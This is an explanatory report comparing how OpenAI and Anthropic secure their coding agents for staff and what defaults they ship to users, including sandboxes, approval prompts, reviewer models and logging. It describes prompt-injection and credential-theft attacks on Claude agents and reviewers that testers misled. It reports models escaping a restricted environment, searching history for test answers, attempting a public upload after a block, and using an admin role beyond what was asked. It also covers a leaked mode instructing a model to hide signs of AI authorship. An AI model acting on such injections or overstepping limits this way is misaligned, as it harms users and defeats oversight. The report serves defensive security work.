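# How AI developers secure their own agents, and the defaults they ship to users

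## Agent security settings and how to compare them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, unlike a chatbot, which returns text. It runs commands, edits files, browses the web or sends email, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both sell agents and use much the same agents internally. Each has also published some of the security rules for its own staff, so anyone can compare those rules with the settings a new customer gets, and the two often differ.

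OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents. A programmer installs one on a laptop, opens a folder of code and types a request, such as finding out why a test fails. David Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, describes Codex as managing a conversation between the user and a model running in the cloud. The model proposes a command, the program on the laptop runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Without restrictions, such an agent can do whatever its user can do from that machine, including reading private keys, deleting a directory, installing software and pushing code to a company's servers.

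Personal agents bring the same technology to people who do not program. Anthropic's Claude Cowork works on documents in a folder that the user picks, and Claude in Chrome operates a web browser. The ChatGPT desktop app can edit files and run commands, and once the user connects other services, such as email, it can read or change information in them. Users of personal agents may have no idea what a given command does, which matters a good deal when choosing a safeguard.

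### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker.

A user may ask for something harmful on purpose, run a destructive command without understanding it, tell the agent to skip an annoying check, or carelessly run a prompt written by an attacker. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker in an internal exercise tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Nothing marked the instructions as suspicious, because they came from the user.

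The model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a restricted environment to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Engineers call a model overeager when it pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. Better models misread situations less often, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

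Outside attackers mostly target an agent through the content it reads. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in that content to divert the agent from the user's task. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents gives the simple example of a README, the file that explains a software project, containing instructions that the agent then follows. In an attack on Claude Cowork that outsiders disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account.

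### The safeguards

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides for beginners, reduces every permission system to what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission.

A *sandbox* is a technical boundary that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. In coding agents, the operating system usually enforces this boundary, so it holds regardless of what the model tries to do. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex typically starts in a sandbox that lets the agent edit files only in the current project folder and blocks its commands from using the network. Heavier sandboxes run the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders that the user shares with it.

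An *approval prompt* is a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. For example, if Codex needs to download a software package but the sandbox blocks the network, Codex stops and shows the user the command. Personal agents use approval prompts too. OpenAI offers an "Always ask" setting for apps that people connect to ChatGPT, and Anthropic offers a manual mode in which Claude in Chrome pauses before each action. Prompts depend on someone reading them, and users become less attentive as they answer more of them, a problem called approval fatigue.

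Users can reduce the number of prompts by writing rules about which commands to allow, ask about or block. These rules offer less protection than they appear to. UT Austin's slides point out that a rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, does not stop a script that deletes the same files. Users can also turn on a *bypass mode*, which lets the agent act without approval prompts. In Codex, the Full access setting also removes the sandbox, but the two controls are separable, so a user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox.

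*Automatic review* uses a second model, instead of the user, to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's version is auto mode and OpenAI's is Auto-review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewing model blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. In Codex, the reviewer sees only actions that would otherwise have required the user's approval, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed, or could word a request so that it seemed harmless.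 They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not claim that it guarantees security.

*Egress control* limits the outside addresses to which an agent can send data. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company lets its staff's agents reach a list of expected addresses, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks others, such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text for others to read. A block works against careless users, overeager models and prompt injections because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. However, an attacker can still send stolen data to permitted addresses. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the stolen files went to Anthropic's own servers, which the product has to contact to work.

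*Managed configuration* means settings that an administrator enforces and a user cannot override. For instance, an administrator can forbid Codex from running without its sandbox. If an employee then asks for full access, Codex falls back to a permitted setting and notifies the employee. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates these "requirements" from "managed defaults". Managed defaults are starting values that the employee can change during a session and Codex restores at the next launch, so they are not managed configuration in the strict sense.

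The settings described so far act before or during an action. *Telemetry* records what someone asked of the agent, what it did, and what the user or the system allowed or refused. An alert from OpenAI's security software can show that Codex started a suspicious process on a laptop, and the Codex logs also show the request that led to it. *Offline monitoring* is the review of such records after the actions have taken place. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a model reads the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they end, including the agents' internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Such monitoring can reveal a pattern that nobody would have spotted in a single approval prompt, but it cannot retrieve a file that has already been sent out.

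### Four questions for each safeguard

A list of features will not show how a company treats itself and its customers, because most of these safeguards exist somewhere in most of the products. Four questions do better:

1. What does the company enforce on its own staff?
2. What does a new user get without changing anything?
3. What can that user switch on?
4. What can a customer's administrator enforce?

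A company's *internal practice* is the settings and rules it has for its own staff. The *default* is the setting a new user gets on a stated plan and date. A *gap* is a difference between the two for the same safeguard, and either can be stricter. Whether a customer can close the gap, and how much effort that takes, depends on what users can switch on and what administrators can enforce.

OpenAI, for example, collects logs from its staff's Codex agents, and its published configuration includes the text of their prompts. After an alert, an AI system reviews the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. As of June 2026, OpenAI ships Codex with log export off by default. Users can turn it on with a few lines in a settings file, choosing where the logs go and whether they contain prompts. Administrators can set it for a whole workforce, although OpenAI's example places it among the managed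 defaults. The gap between OpenAI's own setup and a new user's is therefore in the default, since the product already includes log export.

A gap can also be in the product itself. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox to turn on, so Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI could close the telemetry gap by changing one value, but the Windows sandbox took engineering work.

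The questions also help readers avoid mistaking other differences for gaps. As of October 2026, Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox for the agent's shell commands off by default. Codex starts with its sandbox on. Buyers should know this, and UT Austin's slides list as a common misunderstanding the belief that a newly installed agent is already confined to its project. But this is a difference between two companies' products, and whether it is also a gap depends on what Anthropic requires of its own engineers.

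A setting can also be switched on without being in force. If a component that the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and a user or administrator has to change another setting to make it quit instead. Codex has a similar weakness. If it fails to download requirements from OpenAI's servers and the machine has no valid saved copy, it continues without them.

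### Why a difference is not yet a fault

AI developers have more to lose than most of their customers. They hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also operate production systems that many millions of people use. Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A student's laptop holds nothing comparable, and the spies and criminals who might work for months to steal a model have little reason to target the student. Anthropic's deployment guide applies the same reasoning to customers,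 noting that a developer on a laptop does not need the same security as a company that processes many clients' data on one system.

Developers also employ security teams, and some safeguards are of little use without one. Logs, for example, help only if somebody reads them. For a person working alone, exporting logs could create a second copy of private material that nobody opens. OpenAI itself advises against recording prompt text unless a policy explicitly allows it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data. These are reasonable arguments for the telemetry default for individuals, but they are less convincing for business customers with their own security staff.

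Having a security team can also justify looser settings. OpenAI's staff agents may contact the listed addresses without asking, while a new user's agent starts with no network access for its commands. Users' expertise can justify looser settings too. Anthropic put the first version of Claude Cowork inside a full virtual machine because it did not expect office workers to judge shell commands, which programmers using Claude Code usually can. Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent, which implies that the public should sometimes get stricter settings than staff.

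These reasons don't justify every difference between a developer's internal settings and the defaults it ships. A README containing malicious instructions is as dangerous to a student as to an engineer at OpenAI, and both are likely to keep passwords and keys on the machine. The phishing prompt that worked at Anthropic targeted ordinary cloud credentials, which thousands of small firms also hold. When a company protects its staff against a threat its customers also face, the special value of model weights explains very little of the gap, which must have another cause, perhaps cost or convenience.

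### Defaults change with plan, platform and date

In July 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode, with approval prompts for most edits, commands and network use. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, but kept Manual for Enterprise and API customers. By 24 November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, in version 2.1.283 or later. Scripted runs in the newest versions still started in Manual, as did organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

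A claim such as "Claude Code asks before it runs a command" can be true for one customer and false for another at the same time, because an agent's security settings can depend on the platform as much as the plan, and even on the folder. Codex lacked a Windows sandbox in September 2025 but had one by June 2026, while Claude Code still ran commands unsandboxed on native Windows in October 2026. Codex recommends read-only access when a folder has no version control, the system that lets programmers undo changes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") said that Auto-review and Full access do not appear in the ChatGPT desktop app's permissions menu until the user enables them in the settings. OpenAI delivers managed requirements from its servers only to customers on Business and Enterprise plans, though an administrator can also install a requirements file directly on a machine.

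## OpenAI's Codex: the staff configuration and the public default

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI published the settings it uses for its staff's Codex agents, with extracts from the configuration files. The extracts contain actual values, so anyone can compare them with the public documentation line by line.

Most of them come from two files. `requirements.toml` holds rules that staff cannot override, and OpenAI uses it for the sandbox, the network and web search. `config.toml` is Codex's ordinary settings file. OpenAI sets Auto-review there, so the extracts don't show that engineers have to use it, and some apparently didn't. At the end of April, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review accounted for "a majority" of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that staff used in the Codex desktop app.

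### What OpenAI sets for its staff

Engineers at OpenAI can run Codex in two sandbox modes. In read-only mode, the agent can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands within certain folders. OpenAI adds each engineer's `~/development` folder to those folders so the agent can work across several projects. OpenAI does not allow its engineers to use `danger-full-access`, the mode that removes the sandbox.

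Engineers can't switch the sandbox off for a session, but individual commands routinely run outside it, either because a reviewer approves them or because a rule allows them. OpenAI's published rules let Codex read proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect a computing cluster without asking, since these commands change nothing. Other rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

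Under the settings in the network extract, the agent can always reach Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own sites. It can also connect to programs on the same machine, which a developer needs when testing a website before release. Web searches can return only pages from OpenAI's index. This means an attacker can't count on the agent fetching a page they have just altered, although an indexed page could also contain malicious instructions.

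For OpenAI's staff, Codex keeps login details and the credentials that connect it to outside tools in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords. The sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine, so the agent might be able to read a login key stored in an ordinary file.

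Staff must sign in through OpenAI's company workspace, which applies its controls to their sessions and records their activity in its compliance logs. The logs that Codex exports cover prompts, tool calls, approval decisions and network blocks. After an alert, OpenAI's AI triage agent and security team use these exported logs to separate normal behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation. OpenAI also uses them to adjust the rollout, for instance by checking how often the network sandbox interrupts people.

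### What a new user gets

A new individual Codex user normally starts in workspace-write mode, with network access off and approval requests going to the user. In early September 2026, OpenAI still recommended this combination for most tasks.

Over the summer, OpenAI removed two alternatives to the default, one looser and one stricter, and left the default unchanged. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes both removals. The looser option was `--full-auto`, an undocumented shortcut that kept the sandbox but turned off approval prompts. Many people had used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent without interruption. The stricter option was `untrusted`, a policy under which Codex asked before running anything except commands it recognised as safe reads.

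In October, a tester for Brethof AI's *Codex review* found that Codex on Linux ran commands in a sandbox by default, but complained that it also sent usage data to OpenAI unless the user turned this off. That data is separate from the log export, so by default OpenAI receives usage data but no log is exported for the user. The most recent account, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026), still presents the file and network limits as ones the user controls.

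| Setting | OpenAI staff, 8 May 2026 | New individual user, latest dated source | Stricter for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Read-only or workspace-write | Workspace-write, but the user can choose full access (September 2026) | Staff |
| Folders the agent can edit | Project folder and `~/development` | Project folder and temporary folders (June 2026) | Individual |
| Reviewer of approval requests | Auto-review | The user (September 2026) | Depends on the user |
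| Network for commands | Some addresses open, some blocked, the rest need approval | Off unless the user approves (September 2026) | Individual |
| Connections to programs on the same machine | Allowed | Blocked (June 2026) | Individual |
| Web search | Indexed pages only | Indexed pages, but the user can choose live search (June 2026) | Staff |
| Login details | Keyring | No required location; the user can choose the keyring (May 2026) | Staff |
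| Sign-in | OpenAI's workspace only | A ChatGPT plan or an API key (October 2026) | Staff |
| Command rules | Some read-only commands skip approval; rules can block dangerous ones | The user can add rules (April 2026) | Depends on the rules |
| Log export | On, with prompts | Off (June 2026) | Staff |

OpenAI gives the public stricter default network settings than its own engineers, but users can easily lose that protection. Codex has one setting that turns on network access for commands and another that filters traffic by address, and both are off by default. According to OpenAI, the filter has no effect unless network access is also on, and turning on network access alone lets commands connect to any outside address. A user who finds the default too strict and changes only the obvious setting, network access, therefore ends up with looser restrictions than OpenAI's staff.

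Full access similarly removes the sandbox and the approval prompts, and it switches web search from indexed pages to live ones unless the user has set it otherwise. An OpenAI engineer who is tired of prompts can't turn on full access under the published requirements. OpenAI addressed this problem for its own staff with Auto-review.

### How Auto-review works

Each time Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, for example to contact a website or write to another folder, it sends the planned action and some recent context to a reviewer. In April 2026, the reviewer was a second Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

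The reviewer checks whether the action would send out data, search for credentials, weaken security in a lasting way or destroy something, and rates its risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough evidence that the user authorised them. For example, a clear request to delete a particular folder counts in favour of deleting it. The reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

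When the reviewer refuses, it gives the agent a reason. At OpenAI, the agent then found an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases. Codex stops the run after repeated refusals, which makes it harder for the agent to keep trying until the reviewer approves something.

Trębacz and colleagues argue against having the main agent judge its own actions, because an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, and developers can test and improve its judgement separately.

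OpenAI has since applied the same design to persistent agents, such as OpenClaw, that it runs inside the company. By November 2026, it had described how it combined Codex sandboxing and Auto-review with agent identities and activity records to run these agents.

### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions instead of 3, a difference that Trębacz and colleagues describe as roughly 200 times fewer stops.

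OpenAI also sampled staff sessions from March 2026 and found that Auto-review would have approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This is a sensible test of whether Auto-review gets in users' way. But it counts the users' approvals as correct, and OpenAI lists approval without understanding among the problems with manual prompts.

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a good safety test, so the researchers turned to existing and synthetic test sets:

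| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | Refusing the action | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Refusing the action | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Refusing at least one action in the session | 96.1% |

The prompt-injection result depends heavily on the choice of attacks, falling from 99.3% to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let the extra cases through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but the 99.3% covers only the categories where the reviewer did best. In the overeagerness test, nearly one in ten bad actions got through.

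The published results don't include the number of cases in each test or how people did on the same cases. Without that human comparison, they can't establish that Auto-review is safer than a user, whether attentive or tired.

The better argument for Auto-review is that people annoyed by prompts write broad rules to avoid them. OpenAI's researchers found that a sizable minority of the company's internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule lets the agent run nearly any code outside the sandbox with no review. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex with neither sandbox nor prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns users that "broad rules often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard."

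Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default", but in September OpenAI still had users answer the prompts themselves by default. One reason for caution is that Auto-review makes extra model calls, which can count towards a customer's usage. Another is that OpenAI measured the approval rate on its own engineers' work. Unlike a student, those engineers have a security team to support them if the reviewer makes a mistake, and separate monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

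Still, the people least able to judge a shell command are also the most likely to approve it blindly. Even if OpenAI keeps manual approval as the default, it could make Auto-review easier to find. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review through the same settings step as Full access, although only Full access removes the sandbox. They must then select Auto-review separately.

### Windows before and after the sandbox

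On Windows, OpenAI once had no good default to offer, only constant prompts or full access. macOS and Linux have built-in tools for confining a program and everything it starts. Windows had several partial equivalents, and Wiesen explains why the team rejected them:

- AppContainer suits an app that knows in advance what it will need, whereas a coding agent may call on almost any program.
- Windows Sandbox runs a separate, disposable desktop. Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include the feature anyway.
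- Integrity labels could mark the project folder as open to low-trust programs, but then every low-trust program on the machine could write there.

So the team built its own sandbox. The first prototype gave the sandbox a made-up Windows identity with permission to write only in the project folder and any other folders the user had added. Windows let a command change a file only if the real user had permission and so did at least one identity on a short list that included the sandbox's. This confined edits without requiring administrator rights.

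Blocking network access was harder because Windows Firewall generally needs an administrator to set it up. Instead, the prototype changed settings that many programs check before going online, pointing them at a dead address, and placed dummy versions of common connection tools where the system would find them first. This stopped ordinary tools from connecting, but a program that ignored those settings or opened its own connection could still reach the network. Wiesen judged this too weak to stop malicious code.

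The redesign needs administrator permission once, during setup. Codex then creates two extra Windows accounts and adds a firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. Commands that should stay offline run under that account, so the block also applies to any programs they start. Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, so setup has to grant the new accounts read access to the places a developer's tools need. Codex, running as the real user, also couldn't reliably launch a restricted command under another account, so the team added a small program that starts under the sandbox account and launches the command from there.

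InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) covered the work in June 2026. OpenAI's documentation that month listed an "elevated" and an "unelevated" setting for Windows. If the unelevated one still works like the prototype, people without administrator rights on their laptops have the weaker network protection.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells Linux users to install bubblewrap first, and on Ubuntu 24.04 they may also need to load an extra security profile. Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing. According to Vaughan, the sandbox on Linux and Windows has failed closed since version 0.150.0, blocking the agent's access to forbidden paths.

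### What an individual can copy

Users can reproduce much of the staff configuration in minutes. Auto-review takes one line in `config.toml` or a change in the desktop app's settings, and the keyring takes another line or two. Users don't need to change the sandbox, which is on by default, or web search, which already uses indexed pages.

OpenAI's network policy takes more care to set up, because the user has to turn on both the network and the filter and then list the permitted addresses. If the filter is on and the list is empty, Codex blocks every outside address, so forgetting to fill in the list is a safe mistake. Users can save different limits for different projects as named profiles, a feature that OpenAI's *Permissions* described in July 2026.

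Command rules are just as quick to write but easier to get wrong. OpenAI recommends allowing narrow commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and advises against allowing every command that starts with `python` or `curl`.

An individual can't really copy the enforcement. Someone who administers their own laptop could install a requirements file that forbids full access, but could also delete it, whereas an employee can't delete a file that an administrator controls. Since about 22 September 2026, according to the code-tracking site Navigara, administrators have also been able to force automatic review for particular models, which would settle the question that OpenAI's own extracts leave open. An individual without a company workspace also can't restrict sign-in to one, and OpenAI offers its compliance logs only to Enterprise and Edu customers.

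A person working alone may be able to use the session transcripts that Auto-review saves on the machine by default instead of exported logs, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse the transcripts before changing any permissions. A small firm could not reproduce OpenAI's triage system just by copying the published configuration, because the system depends on security software that raises alerts and a team that acts on them.

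## Claude Code: from approval prompts to automatic review

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, users supervised it mainly through approval prompts. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison about reading every prompt "extremely carefully" in that period and often refusing approval (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for its staff and for nearly everyone who uses Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, so a second model now does most of the reviewing.

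### Staff first, then customers

Anthropic usually gives new features to its staff before the public, as it did with auto mode. Wu says that employees had used it since January 2026, and that by early July "almost every single person" at the company did. On 7 August, Anthropic described auto mode as the default for all internal use of Claude Code. The company hasn't published the date it became the default, which could have been any time between January and early August.

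The public timeline starts on 24 March with a launch post, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| January | Start using auto mode | Approval prompts by default, no auto mode |
| 24 March | | Research preview: Team plan users can turn it on |
| Early June | | Option for people who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
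| 10 July | Almost everyone uses it | Available to all Claude Code users, still off by default |
| 7 August | Anthropic confirms it is the staff default | |
| 14 August | | Default on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | | Default on every plan and cloud provider, in a terminal or VS Code |
| Late October | | Planned default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

In August, Anthropic said Enterprise and API customers would get the new default within about a month, after administrators had time to review it. The switch came slightly later, on 28 September, according to Anthropic's changelog. Administrators can still choose a different starting mode for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to change.

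On 29 September, Anthropic made some scripted runs, where nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, start in auto mode. It returned them to Manual in a later version. In Manual, a scripted run denies any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for that approval in advance.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

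Auto mode is a default, but Anthropic hasn't said that its staff must use it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says it has sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers on "the most autonomous forms of internal agent use". It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that they could do so at the time. A customer's administrator can forbid bypass mode with one setting. Anthropic's articles on auto mode don't say whether it applies that setting to its own engineers, whereas OpenAI publishes its ban on full access.

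On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally revealed some of Claude Code's instructions for employees when it released a version containing about 512,000 lines of the tool's source code. Anthropic told VentureBeat (2026) that the cause was human error in packaging, and that the release exposed no customer data or credentials. According to VentureBeat, the code included an "Undercover" mode for Anthropic's contributions to public software projects. In this mode, the model was instructed to keep internal information, model names and signs of AI authorship out of commit messages, the notes that accompany code changes. VentureBeat reported no separate permission settings for employees. Customers now have a partial equivalent of Undercover mode, since by November auto mode's default rules blocked the agent from putting internal code names or file paths into public repositories without the user's authorisation.

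### How auto mode decides

As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and for the first time the agent reads something outside its working folders.
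3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, the model that allows or blocks actions. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude usually learns which rule it broke and looks for another way.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules of the kind that undermine Codex's Auto-review, such as one allowing every command that begins with `python`. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one allowing `npm test`, stay in force.

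Claude Code's classifier has a harder task than Auto-review. Because Claude Code has no sandbox by default, the classifier has to assess many ordinary commands and is usually the main protection the user's machine has against a bad one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, explains how the classifier works. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, first gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter and skip this slower check.

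The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It left out tool output because an attacker's instructions would appear there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the action because the agent is sending passwords to an address that the user never mentioned.

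The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the classifier more, it missed more overeager actions. When given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Much of the classifier's prompt is about what counts as permission. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. Anthropic took many of the examples from a log of incidents inside the company. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such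 as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. Some actions stay blocked even then, such as sending secrets outside, which requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them until the user lifts them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set a limit, and the limit with it. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

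By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it. A company has to list its other servers and storage before the agent can send data there freely. Anthropic keeps changing the rules, sometimes making them less strict. In March, the rules blocked the agent from pushing code straight to a project's main branch. By November, they generally allowed it, although the list of blocked actions had grown much longer.

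Before a web page, file or command output reaches Claude, a separate probe checks it for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning telling Claude to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. The attacker then has to influence Claude despite the warning and get it to choose an action that the classifier labels safe and authorised.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these limits. The original design ended a scripted run at this point because there was no user to ask. By November, Claude Code instead refused the action and let the agent continue, so an unattended agent can keep trying past the point where a person would normally step in.

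Besides the attempted public upload and the mass process kill described earlier, Anthropic has reported a third action that auto mode stopped inside the company. An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier flagged the mismatch between the request and the role. The three incidents illustrate well what the classifier is for, but Anthropic chose them, so they don't show how often it works.

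### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people turn down plans for many reasons unrelated to security.

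How users avoid prompts is better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For those sessions, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review, so even a mediocre classifier would have been an improvement.

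To find out how well people review the commands they see, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

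Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers caught only 6, so keeping the prompts as a backup would have added little protection, at least with reviewers like these. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance did not depend on session length.

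The testers weren't working on their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. A programmer connected to a live customer database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. It's hard to say how these effects balance out, but real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

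A more serious limitation is that clearly dangerous commands are relatively easy for a classifier to catch. It is harder to catch harmful actions that look like a sensible way of doing what the user asked. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

### Missed actions and false alarms

Anthropic published such tests in March. One used ordinary tool calls from its staff, to measure false alarms. Another used 52 real overeager actions, and the last used synthetic attempts to send data out:

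| Test | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter and more annoying auto mode, but it accepted some extra risk for convenience. That choice is defensible, given how many users turn off annoying safeguards.

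Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes it tried helped more than they hurt.

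The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so it is a rough estimate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out any harmful actions nobody noticed. Anthropic has since moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more information, but its August article has no new result for this test.

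The 0.4% false-alarm rate may not hold for customers, because it comes from Anthropic's staff. A firm that hasn't told the classifier about its internal servers can expect more mistaken blocks. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

Some evidence comes from customers, but Anthropic collected it for an article promoting the feature. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said that auto mode had needed little tuning. His one change was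 to set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

### Harm in real sessions

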